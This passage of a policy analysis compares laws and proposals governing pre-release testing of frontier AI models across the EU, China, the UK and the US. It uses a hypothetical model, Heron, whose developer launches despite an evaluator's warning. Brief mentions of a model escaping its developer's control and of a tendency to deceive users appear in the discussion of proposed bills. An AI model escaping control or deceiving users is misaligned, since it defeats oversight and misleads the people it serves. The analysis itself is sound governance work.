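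The Code adds a deadline that Article 55 lacks. A signatory must submit a report on the model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, by the time the model goes on the market. The report must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and describe the evaluations behind that judgement. Unlike the reports that California requires, it is usually confidential, so it can include details that would help an attacker.

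A signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it has provided an interim report and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The signatory must still finish the assessment before launch, but for about three weeks the regulator may not have enough information to spot a poor test.

The Code excuses a company from outside evaluation if it can't find an evaluator or if its model is comparably safe to an earlier one. Evaluators are so few that a failed search could become an easy excuse, so the Code requires companies to search early and suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A company that still finds nobody must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

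The Code is less clear about how much access the evaluator should get. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" may refer to best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods, and they match these to their three levels of access. A developer could defend black-box access as best practice while an evaluator insisted that the state of the art required fine-tuning. The Code gives them no quick way to settle the dispute before launch, and the evaluator has no power to enforce it.

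If Heron's developer had signed the Code, the short testing period would be a problem. The developer gave its evaluator five working days instead of the Code's usual 20, and a launch date chosen before testing began is not a good explanation for the difference.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a provider. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the provider complied, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The provider must give access to the model, through an interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can fine it for refusing.

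If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing either, it may open talks with the provider and make commitments the provider offers legally binding. A company's promise to retest its model could thus become a duty that the company can no longer drop by revising its safety framework.

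The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. If a developer's only revenue were $5 million a day from one model, its turnover would be about $1.8 billion a year and its maximum fine about $55 million. That is more than the $40 million it could earn by launching the model eight days early. But the Commission would first have to show that the company had intentionally or negligently broken the act, and it could impose a smaller fine.

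These powers mostly apply after a launch. The Commission can restrict a dangerous model, but unless it already has strong evidence, it will probably need weeks or months to obtain documents, evaluate the model and hear the company's answer. A developer that skips a test can keep selling the model in the meantime.

The Commission does not appear to have announced a fine, a market restriction or a compulsory evaluation of a general-purpose model by early December 2026, four months after it gained the power to impose them. That is a short time for a new regulator, and it may have sent requests for information without announcing them. Developers therefore know the largest fine they could face but have little idea how likely a fine is.

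### China and the United Kingdom

China's rules come closest to making a public launch depend on an assessment. Its 2023 Interim Measures apply to generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A company offering such a service must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm and model with registries run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). The Chinese search company Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public at the end of August 2023 only after receiving approval.

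A developer can't lawfully open the service to the public until it has completed this kind of assessment. But unlike the evaluations described so far, the system is closely tied to information control and restrictions on content, so a model could meet the regulator's political requirements without anyone having measured whether it can help build a weapon. The rules also concern services offered to the public, so a company that uses a powerful model only in its own laboratory might never have to file it.

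The article warns the United States against copying this approach and argues that safety reviews can gradually become licensing. It recommends that any American review cover only clearly defined dangers and have fixed timelines, appeal rights and protection from political interference. Without these safeguards, a regulator could hold back a model for reasons unrelated to its test results.

No UK statute gives the AI Security Institute a right to test a model before release. Developers give it access by agreement. Anthropic therefore broke no British testing law when it reportedly declined to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute's larger budget helps it test the models it receives, but developers still don't have to hand models over or wait for its report.

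### Disclosure, testing and release

| Law or arrangement | Who is covered | Is a test required? | Is an outsider required? | Must the developer wait? | Must it act on the result? | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500 million revenue | Only as its framework promises | No, but it must disclose any role | Only as its framework promises | Only as its framework promises | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
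| California SB 813 | Auditors seeking state designation | No | No | No | No | Loss of designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors of compliance with state law | No | No | No | No | Removal from registry and referral | Registration required from 1 January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Only as its framework promises | No, but it must disclose any role | Only as its framework promises, apart from filing a company statement | Only as its framework promises | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing | 1 January 2027 |
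| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Only as its framework promises | Yes, for an annual audit | Not for the audit | No duty to adopt recommendations in the engrossed text | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Yes | No | No fixed waiting period | Yes, it must mitigate risks | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
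| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | Yes | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, for its own full assessment | Yes, until it judges the risk acceptable | None of its own; the AI Act's fines apply to breaches of the act | From 2025, for signatories |
| China's Interim Measures | Public services able to influence opinion or mobilise people | Yes, a security assessment | The regulator handles the filing | Yes | Yes, in practice, to get approval | Orders to correct or suspend the service | August 2023 |
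| UK testing by agreement | Developers that agree | No | No | No | No | None | No statute |

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require developers to disclose tests. They require a particular test only if the developer has promised it, although Illinois will also have an auditor check. Heron's developer could probably meet the three laws' release-day requirements with a system card that honestly described five days of outside testing and an unfinished report.

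Article 55 requires the test itself. Heron's developer did test for biological and cyber risks, so the Commission would ask whether its methods were good enough. It would also ask why the company launched Heron without tightening the filters after learning that the model could complete new steps of a network intrusion. The developer would have to justify that decision even if it had disclosed everything and broken no promise.

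China makes some releases depend on a completed assessment. The Code of Practice sets a similar condition for companies that sign it, but each company assesses its own model and decides when the risk is acceptable. Under the Code, Heron's developer could still have launched on 18 March if it had finished its own assessment, justified the short outside evaluation and judged the remaining risk acceptable. In China, it would also have needed the regulator's approval.

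## Do recommendations from inspectors and advisers create obligations?

Heron's evaluator could recommend a two-week delay but couldn't impose one. A recommendation is legally binding only if something else gives it force, such as a statute, a contract, a licence condition or an official's order. Many expert bodies that advise governments can't impose their recommendations either. Public agencies still follow most of their advice, but unlike a developer, they usually have to respond to it publicly.

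### Orders and refused certificates

Some inspectors can issue binding orders. Under a 1977 law, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the operator to withdraw the miners. An operator who leaves them underground breaks the law even if nobody gets hurt.

A certificate is a release gate, like the approval a new medicine needs. An airline can't fly a new aircraft without an airworthiness certificate, so if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refuses one, the aircraft stays on the ground without a separate order.

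Heron's evaluator could have forbidden the launch on 12 March if it had had an inspector's powers. If Heron had needed a certificate, the evaluator could have prevented the launch by leaving its report unfinished. The evidence about network intrusion would have been the same in either case. A better test might have made the evaluator's advice more persuasive, but only a change in the law or the contract could have made it binding. A bill in Congress would make recommendations from the National Security Agency binding.

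### Crash investigators, auditors and inspectors general

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent more of them. It can't make rules for airlines or railways, but when it sends a recommendation to the secretary of transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days. Under the statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *49 USC 1135*, the secretary can adopt the whole recommendation, adopt part of it, or refuse it. The reply must include a timetable for anything the secretary adopts and reasons for anything the secretary refuses.

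In July 2026 the Department of Transportation (2026) replaced its 1994 procedures for replying to NTSB recommendations. Its agencies now have 30 days to answer an urgent recommendation and must meet the NTSB at least quarterly about those still open. If an agency and the NTSB reach an impasse, for example over the cost of a new regulation, the agency has to tell the secretary's policy office. An official can still refuse a recommendation, but can't easily do so without senior people finding out.

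The NTSB also grades the replies to its recommendations. *Aviation Recommendations*, published by PHMSA, the federal agency for pipelines and hazardous materials, lists "Open Unacceptable Response" among the grades. By the board's count, recipients have adopted more than four in five of its recommendations. One reason is that the FAA can turn a recommendation into a directive that aircraft owners must obey. If the regulator won't act, the board has to persuade Congress. For example, the board wants aircraft in busy airspace to carry equipment that receives the positions of other aircraft nearby. When it compared the ROTOR Act and the ALERT Act, it found that only the ROTOR Act contained this requirement.

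The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. A statute published by govinfo gives an agency that receives a GAO recommendation 180 days to tell Congress and GAO what it has done or plans to do. The U.S. Congress' *Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act* (2019) also requires agencies to report outstanding recommendations when they request their annual budgets. According to GAO's performance reports, agencies usually carry out between 70% and 80% of its recommendations within four years.

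GAO depends on agencies for information, much as an evaluator depends on a developer. A duty to answer an auditor's recommendations is of little use if the auditor can't get enough information to make any. In September 2026, GAO couldn't establish how much access the cost-cutting group DOGE had to six agencies' computer systems. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reports that agencies withheld records and that two of them challenged GAO's authority to investigate.

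An agency can also accept a GAO recommendation and then do very little about it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 on the Defense Department, asks Congress to consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, one of these was to assign responsibility and set a deadline for identifying the department's AI workforce. The department accepted two new recommendations, including one to fill vacancies in its Responsible AI Division, where only three of ten positions were filled in February.

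Inspectors general work inside the agencies they examine but report to Congress as well as to the agency's head. They can demand documents. Agencies normally have six months to decide what to do about an audit's recommendations. The law bars inspectors general from running programmes, because they would then be auditing their own decisions, so the agency's managers decide whether to carry out the recommendations or reject them.

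### How often the FDA follows its advisers

Before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve a drug, it can ask a committee of outside experts to vote, but the vote doesn't bind the agency. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) compared 298 votes from 2010 to 2021 with the FDA's eventual decisions and found that 88% matched. It cites earlier studies in which the agency departed from 22% of votes between 2008 and 2015, and from 28% of votes on new drugs between 1997 and 2006.

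The 88% figure may overstate the committees' influence. Of the 207 votes on new drugs, 147 were in favour, so an agency that ignored its advisers and approved everything would still have matched 71% of them. Votes against approval are a better test of influence. A year after such a vote, the FDA had not approved 88% of the drugs. By November 2022 it had approved a third of all the drugs voted against, not counting those that won a second vote. Many of these approvals came years later, perhaps because of new evidence, but the FDA rarely asked the committee to review the drug again.

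In three cancer cases, FDA advisory committees gave advice much like that of Heron's evaluator, voting to delay approval until clinical trial results were available. The FDA waited for the results before approving a new use of pembrolizumab, but approved selinexor and olaparib without waiting. The agency also decides when to ask for advice, and it has been asking less often. Its drug committees met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021.

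The FDA can overrule an advisory committee, but it is a public body that has examined the drug and could have refused it. A developer that overrules an evaluator is making the final decision about a product it sells.

| Adviser | Who receives the advice | What the recipient has to do | Who can make the advice binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of transportation | Reply within 90 days, with a timetable or reasons for refusing | The FAA and other transport regulators, or Congress |
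| GAO | Federal agencies | Report within 180 days on what they have done or plan to do | The head of the agency, or Congress |
| Inspector general | The inspector's own agency | Decide how to respond, usually within six months for audits | The head of the agency, or Congress |
| FDA advisory committee | FDA | Consider the vote, but not follow it | FDA |
| Outside AI evaluator | The developer | Nothing, unless a promise, contract or law says otherwise | The developer, by contract, or a regulator with the necessary power |

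These compliance rates don't prove that a deadline or a published reply causes an agency to act. Advisers may avoid recommendations they expect an agency to reject, and they each count compliance differently. Still, these arrangements plausibly help. A deadline makes it harder for an official to ignore a recommendation unnoticed, having to publish reasons makes a weak refusal embarrassing, and regular follow-up keeps attention on the recommendation after the news coverage ends. A regulator with the power to act matters most, because it can overcome a refusal even when embarrassment doesn't.

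These deadlines would be too slow for a model launch. If Heron's developer had 90 days to answer the note of 12 March, its reply would be due on 10 June. Even with the 30-day deadline for an urgent recommendation, the reply would not be due until 11 April, more than three weeks after the launch. A duty to reply would help an evaluator only if the developer had to reply before release.

### Testing rules for the government's own AI

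Federal agencies must test some of the AI they use. The White House budget office (OMB) requires this in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum usually called M-25-21. The requirement applies to "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects people's rights, safety or access to services. Examples include diagnosing patients and deciding who gets public housing.

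Before an agency starts a high-impact use, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results and prepare a plan for reducing the risks. It must also write an impact assessment, have it reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system, and get a signature from the person accepting the risk. For existing uses, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these and other safeguards in place. Agencies must safely stop any use that doesn't comply.

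An agency that can't see a product's code or data may test it by sending it questions, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The second method is convenient, but it lets the vendor see the test. OMB's guidance on buying AI is stricter about independent evaluations. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that the guidance calls for data the vendor can't access and for tests before an agency awards the contract.

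Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement, and the officer can't delegate the decision. The officer has to assess the particular system and conclude in writing that complying would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary, and certify each year that the waiver is still valid. M-25-21 doesn't provide for extensions of the April deadline, whereas the 2024 memorandum it replaced let agencies ask for up to a year more. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The rules on high-impact uses don't apply to intelligence agencies.

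Under a directive that took effect in September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer has wider powers and can waive any of the department's own AI rules, including its bans on certain uses. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) quotes Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who objects that the directive requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date for waivers. But waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives a test that M-25-21 requires, though they might not cover rules that exist only in the department's directive.

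Agencies have hardly used waivers so far. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports one waiver, at the Energy Department, and few other mentions of them. It also reports that NASA hadn't completed the independent review of its one high-impact use, and that the Environmental Protection Agency's only deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet all the requirements. Five large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update. The Labor Department, by contrast, said it had paused or ended every use that didn't meet the requirements.

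An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a use isn't high-impact. In April the Energy Department reclassified two uses as not high-impact. The Department of Health and Human Services put only two of its nearly 450 uses in the category, compared with 59% at the Department of Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* In August the government's personnel office advised that common uses of AI in evaluating job applicants probably don't qualify either, according to Alder's (2026) *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*. M-25-21 presumes that pre-employment screening is high-impact only when the AI's output is a principal basis for the decision, so an agency can argue that its software doesn't qualify because it only helps a recruiter decide.

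These choices show the rule's main weakness, which is that an agency that wants to avoid testing has good reason to dispute the high-impact label. A waiver needs a justification specific to the system, a report to OMB and yearly renewal, while a decision that a use isn't high-impact normally needs much less. The memorandum also creates no rights for the public, so a patient or job applicant can't go to court to demand the missing test. And it governs only agencies, so a developer could still sell private hospitals a model that had failed VA's tests.

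### What an inspector general achieved at VA

VA's use of chatbots illustrates how much effect a recommendation can have. The department lets employees use two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and clinicians have used them to write patient records. Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026) reports that VA hadn't classified the chatbots as high-impact, so it hadn't applied the testing rules that classification requires.

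VA's inspector general began a review in October 2025 and sent the department a preliminary warning about patient safety on 15 January 2026, almost five months before publishing its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). The warning resembles the preliminary note from Heron's evaluator, except that VA's clinicians were already using the chat tools.

The inspector general could not order VA to act, but VA accepted the recommendations and supplied plans for carrying them out. After the January warning, VA had already improved communication between its patient-safety and AI staff and worked with the military's health agency on a way to report AI-related problems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *VA OIG Report Highlights Governance Issues With AI Chat Tools*.

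In one recommendation, VA's inspector general asked the agency to evaluate whether the safeguards on its other high-impact tools "should be adapted" for the chatbots. VA could do that evaluation, decide against adapting them, and never run the tests. The inspector general's June copy of the recommendations still listed them as open, so the office can keep asking what VA decided.

### What follows when an AI evaluator's advice is ignored

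In the EU, an evaluator's finding could reach a regulator through the AI Act's scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the European Commission. The panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel must give reasons for the alert, and at least a simple majority of its members must support it, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025).

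Under the act, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the Commission "may" use its powers to assess the matter after an alert. It could demand documents from Heron's developer or evaluate the model, but it doesn't have to do either, and the alert alone wouldn't stop the launch. The panel would also need to know about the finding to issue an alert, and an evaluator that had signed a strict confidentiality agreement might hesitate to tell it.

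American law has no equivalent panel, so an ignored warning is more likely to matter in court. Suppose an attacker uses Heron to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer for negligence. The hospital has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the damage. Under settled law, a defendant's knowledge of a danger is relevant. The note of 12 March would help prove that the developer knew about the danger six days before launch and had a precaution available.

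Despite the note, the developer could defend itself by showing that it had taken the advice seriously and rejected it for good reasons. Some American judges compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm. Heron earns $5 million a day, so a two-week delay would cost up to $70 million. If the delay would have cut the chance of a $2 billion attack by five percentage points, waiting was worth $100 million and the developer should have done it. At one percentage point, waiting was worth only $20 million, and launching may have been reasonable. Judges and juries seldom have figures this precise, but they still ask whether a precaution was worth its cost.

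In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Ford Pinto. The jury had heard that Ford's own crash tests revealed the weakness of the fuel system. An evaluator's report could similarly be used as evidence that an AI developer knew its model was dangerous. But courts haven't settled whether a model counts as a product, or how far a developer is responsible for crimes that its customers commit. The hospital would also have to prove that the attacker couldn't have done the same damage with another model or after the two-week delay.

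Shareholders could try to hold directors responsible for failing to oversee the company. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for monitoring important risks and not to ignore serious warnings from it. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court let a lawsuit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused fatal listeria infections. Managers had received positive tests for listeria, but the board had no regular system for hearing about food safety.

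The comparison with an AI developer is close if the board never heard about the note of 12 March. If the directors read it, questioned the staff and launched anyway, they would probably not be liable, because these cases require bad faith, not just a poor decision. Courts are also much more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal duties than for taking business risks. Food safety was heavily regulated, whereas no American law requires Heron's evaluation. A shareholder would have a better case if the launch also broke a promise in the company's safety framework, because California law requires the company to keep that promise. Any damages would normally go to the company, not the hospital.

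Developers have no general duty to publish advice against a release. Anthropic chose to publish Apollo's advice about Claude Opus 4. But withholding such advice becomes risky once a company makes claims about safety. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in share-offering documents can still mislead investors if the company leaves out facts that undercut it. One of the court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful when its lawyers have advised the opposite. A developer that tells investors it believes Heron is safe, without mentioning that its evaluator advised waiting, is in a similar position. No court seems to have applied the rule to an AI evaluation yet.

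A contract is the simplest way to make advice binding, because the parties can write down exactly what has to happen. A bank that wants to use Heron could make its purchase depend on a finished evaluation. An evaluator could ask for a clause requiring the developer to respond to its findings in writing before launch. The developer could still reject findings, but it would have to give its reasons early enough for them to be challenged.

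### Does liability discourage developers from asking?

A company can avoid having a record of ignored warnings by never asking for advice. Suppose Heron's developer has a 2% chance of being sued for $1 billion. It has a 20% chance of losing the suit if it received no warning, and a 60% chance if it ignored one. Its expected loss is therefore $4 million if it received no warning and $12 million if it ignored one. If the developer intends to launch regardless of what the evaluator finds, an evaluation that produces a warning adds $8 million to its expected loss, on top of the evaluator's fee.

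Even a developer that asks for an evaluation may try to keep the findings out of court. It can have its lawyers hire the evaluator and then argue that the report is confidential legal advice. It can also ask for the findings by telephone, or for a report without recommendations. The public and other evaluators would then learn less than they do now.

This objection is serious, but it depends on courts excusing ignorance, and they often don't. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. If courts took the same view of AI, a developer that hadn't tested might also have a 60% chance of losing, and it would gain nothing by avoiding the evaluation. The objection also leaves out developers willing to change their plans. Acting on a warning may prevent both the harm and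 the lawsuit, and evidence that they acted on it would help them if someone sued anyway.

Legislators have sometimes protected safety work from lawsuits. Federal law bars the use of the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, though its investigators' factual findings are usually admissible. Under the federal rules of evidence, a company's repairs after an accident can't be used to prove that it was negligent beforehand, because companies might otherwise delay repairs. Neither rule would protect a developer that ignored a warning before the harm occurred. Extending protection to every evaluator's report would remove one of the few consequences a developer faces for disregarding it. It would be better to limit the protection to developers that followed the advice or, before launching, published their reasons for rejecting it.

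## Would a binding rule end the postponement?

The threat of a lawsuit may make a developer more careful, but it doesn't keep a model off the market until testing is finished. Several members of Congress want a law that would. Such a law could stop developers from skipping a review or launching in the middle of one. But it wouldn't supply reviewers, and if there are too few, models will either be released unreviewed or wait in a queue, depending on how the law treats a late review.

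### Thirty days with the National Security Agency

The American AI Security Act would give the NSA much of the power that Heron's evaluator lacked. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models". Before releasing such a model or a substantially modified version of one, a developer would have to give the NSA access to it and explain how the company trained it, tested it and planned to deploy it. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

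The review would take 30 days and could be extended once by another 30 days, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The developer could then generally deploy the model only if it carried out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy anyway.

To keep its launch date of 18 March, Heron's developer would have had to hand over the model by 16 February. If the NSA had found that Heron could carry out parts of a network intrusion and recommended tighter filters, the company would have had to tighten them before launching. If the NSA had taken the extension and still not finished by 17 April, the company could have launched with the old filters. The private evaluator's advice would have been binding only if the NSA had adopted it. A tendency to deceive users might not have come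 up, since the review concerns weapons and cyberattacks.

Congressman Josh Gottheimer argues that review should be mandatory because developers can ignore a voluntary one. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Gottheimer objected that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). He also argues that private evaluators can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

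Thirty calendar days is a reasonable length for a first review. miclchen quotes AEF-1, a 2025 evaluation standard, which states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for a substantially novel system. That is nearly the whole month, which would leave the NSA almost no time to retest a model after the developer fixed it. The NSA would probably need the extension most when it had found something alarming in the first month.

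### Who else could stop a launch

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, relies mainly on regular reports and emergency orders. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As in California, developers would publish a report on each new model before or at release. The biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation. At least every six months, the organisation would report on whether the developer was keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level, including risks from models it uses only internally.

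The bill would give these verifiers a strong reason to report bad news. If a model they had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, they would lose their licence unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. But the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with capacity for the work, so a shortage of verifiers would postpone the duty.

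To stop a model, the commerce secretary would need evidence of an "imminent catastrophic risk", which has the same threshold for deaths and damage as California's SB 53. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary finding. It would usually lapse within 45 days unless replaced by a final order, which would last 90 days and be renewable. Each day of disobedience could cost the company $10 million. These orders could cover development and internal use as well as release, so officials wouldn't have to wait for a launch. But they would need to learn of the danger first, and a verifier's report might be months away.

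Anthropic's draft bill would set a similar threshold and make the government go to court. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes an early version the company has shared with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review developers and their models, and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger. Only the department could then act, by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. If Heron's evaluator had reported on 15 March, the last day allowed, the department would have had three days to prepare a case and persuade a judge before the launch. It would almost certainly have lost, because completing several steps of an intrusion is far less serious than causing $1 billion in damage.

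Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain unsafe models. A developer that objected would have to sue in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would also require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. By mid-September the senators had published no text and hadn't settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, while Cruz favoured "independent judges", according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wasn't part of those talks. Her own framework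 calls for continuous testing by government and private groups, and leaves the penalties to be decided later.

Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before release but could only recommend changes. In September, OpenAI asked Congress for "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers and users intend, which the NSA review would largely leave out. Whether a gate would be stricter than a recommendation depends on who decides if a model has passed. If developers judged their own models, they would keep the control they have under their present frameworks.

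| Proposal | Who could hold back a model | Time for review | If the review is late | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA, through its recommendations | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | The developer may release | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, by emergency order | Verifier reports at least every six months | The launch could apparently go ahead | In House committees; Trahan is rewriting it |
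| Senate draft | The government, subject to challenge in court | Not known | Not known | No text published by mid-September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Regular reviews; 72 hours to report an imminent danger | The launch could go ahead unless a judge halted it | Early private draft |
| OpenAI's June blueprint | Nobody; CAISI would advise | A deadline to be set by law | The developer may release without penalty | Company proposal |
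| OpenAI's September request | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Company proposal |

None of these is about to become law. Bills that haven't passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need Republican votes to end a Senate filibuster. To override a veto by Trump, whose own order disclaims mandatory licensing, they would need a two-thirds majority in each house, which is 290 votes in a full House.

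The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted her changes. One change would let states keep laws at least as strict as the federal one.

The bill is meant to strengthen testing, but as introduced it could postpone part of it. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as testing disclosure and audits, and its section on state laws has no delayed start. The federal duty to publish a safety framework, however, wouldn't begin for at least a year. If courts decided that existing state laws imposed "new" obligations, developers could spend that year without a duty they already have in California.

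### What happens when the reviewer is late

Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, examines OpenAI's June blueprint clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group. She concludes that the blueprint's "mandatory" evaluation is closer to advice. The developer would have to submit its model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response, but it could launch against CAISI's recommendation. Khan thinks disclosure and the threat of liability would be enough for most of the framework, but would be weakest for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit can't undo the release of a pathogen.

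Her other criticism applies equally to the American AI Security Act. Under both proposals, a developer may release its model if the government doesn't finish its review in time. Reviewers are more likely to miss the deadline when they are busy, so the rule would restrain developers least at those times. To prevent this, OpenAI's blueprint would delay the requirement until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but CAISI could start with enough staff and still fall behind when more models arrive.

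Suppose the government has two review teams, and each takes 30 days per model. Together they can review about 24 models a year. If five developers each submit a model every month, all 60 submissions that year would comply with the law, but 36 of the models would reach the market without a completed review. If every review took the full 60 days, the teams would complete only 12, and 48 models would go unreviewed.

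The hypothetical workload of 60 is high. If five developers each released about five models a year, as Anthropic has recently, they would submit about 25. Two teams could nearly keep up if submissions arrived evenly, but developers often launch close together to match their rivals. If five models arrived in the same week, the teams would finish two by day 30 and two more by day 60. The fifth would pass unreviewed when its extension ended, even if it was the most dangerous.

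Under the opposite rule, no developer could release a model until its review was finished. The FDA applies this rule to new drugs, which stay unapproved if the agency misses its target date. The same two teams would then end the first year with 36 models waiting, and the next model to arrive would wait about 18 months for a free team. Nobody would get an unreviewed model, but hospitals and software companies might wait that long for a harmless update.

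Developers would submit fewer models, with more changes in each. They would also have good reason to pay for more reviewers. A 30-day delay would cost Heron's developer $150 million, ten times CAISI's 2026 budget by Transformer's count. Three more teams could review all 60 models on time. If developers paid a fee per submission, the budget would grow with the workload, but experienced testers would still be hard to find.

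The two rules also give different parties a reason to delay. If a missed deadline means release, a developer benefits when the NSA has trouble connecting to its model or has to ask for documents twice. American merger law partly addresses this problem. Companies planning a large merger usually have to wait 30 days after notifying the government, but if officials ask for more information, the waiting period continues until some time after the companies supply it. The clock for an AI review could likewise start only when reviewers have working access. If a missed deadline means no release, the government is more likely to delay, because an official who clears a dangerous model faces more blame than one who holds up a safe one.

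Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic release. This would help with a temporary rush, but if models keep arriving faster than teams can review them, an extension only delays the problem by a month or two.

Sorting the models first would probably do more. Two teams working every day of the year would have 730 working days between them. A three-day check of all 60 models would use 180 of those days and leave enough for 18 full reviews, six fewer than without the checks. But every model would get some scrutiny, and the full reviews could go to the models that looked most dangerous. Congress could then let minor updates go ahead after a missed deadline and hold back models that had shown a large jump in ability.

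### Waiting before internal use

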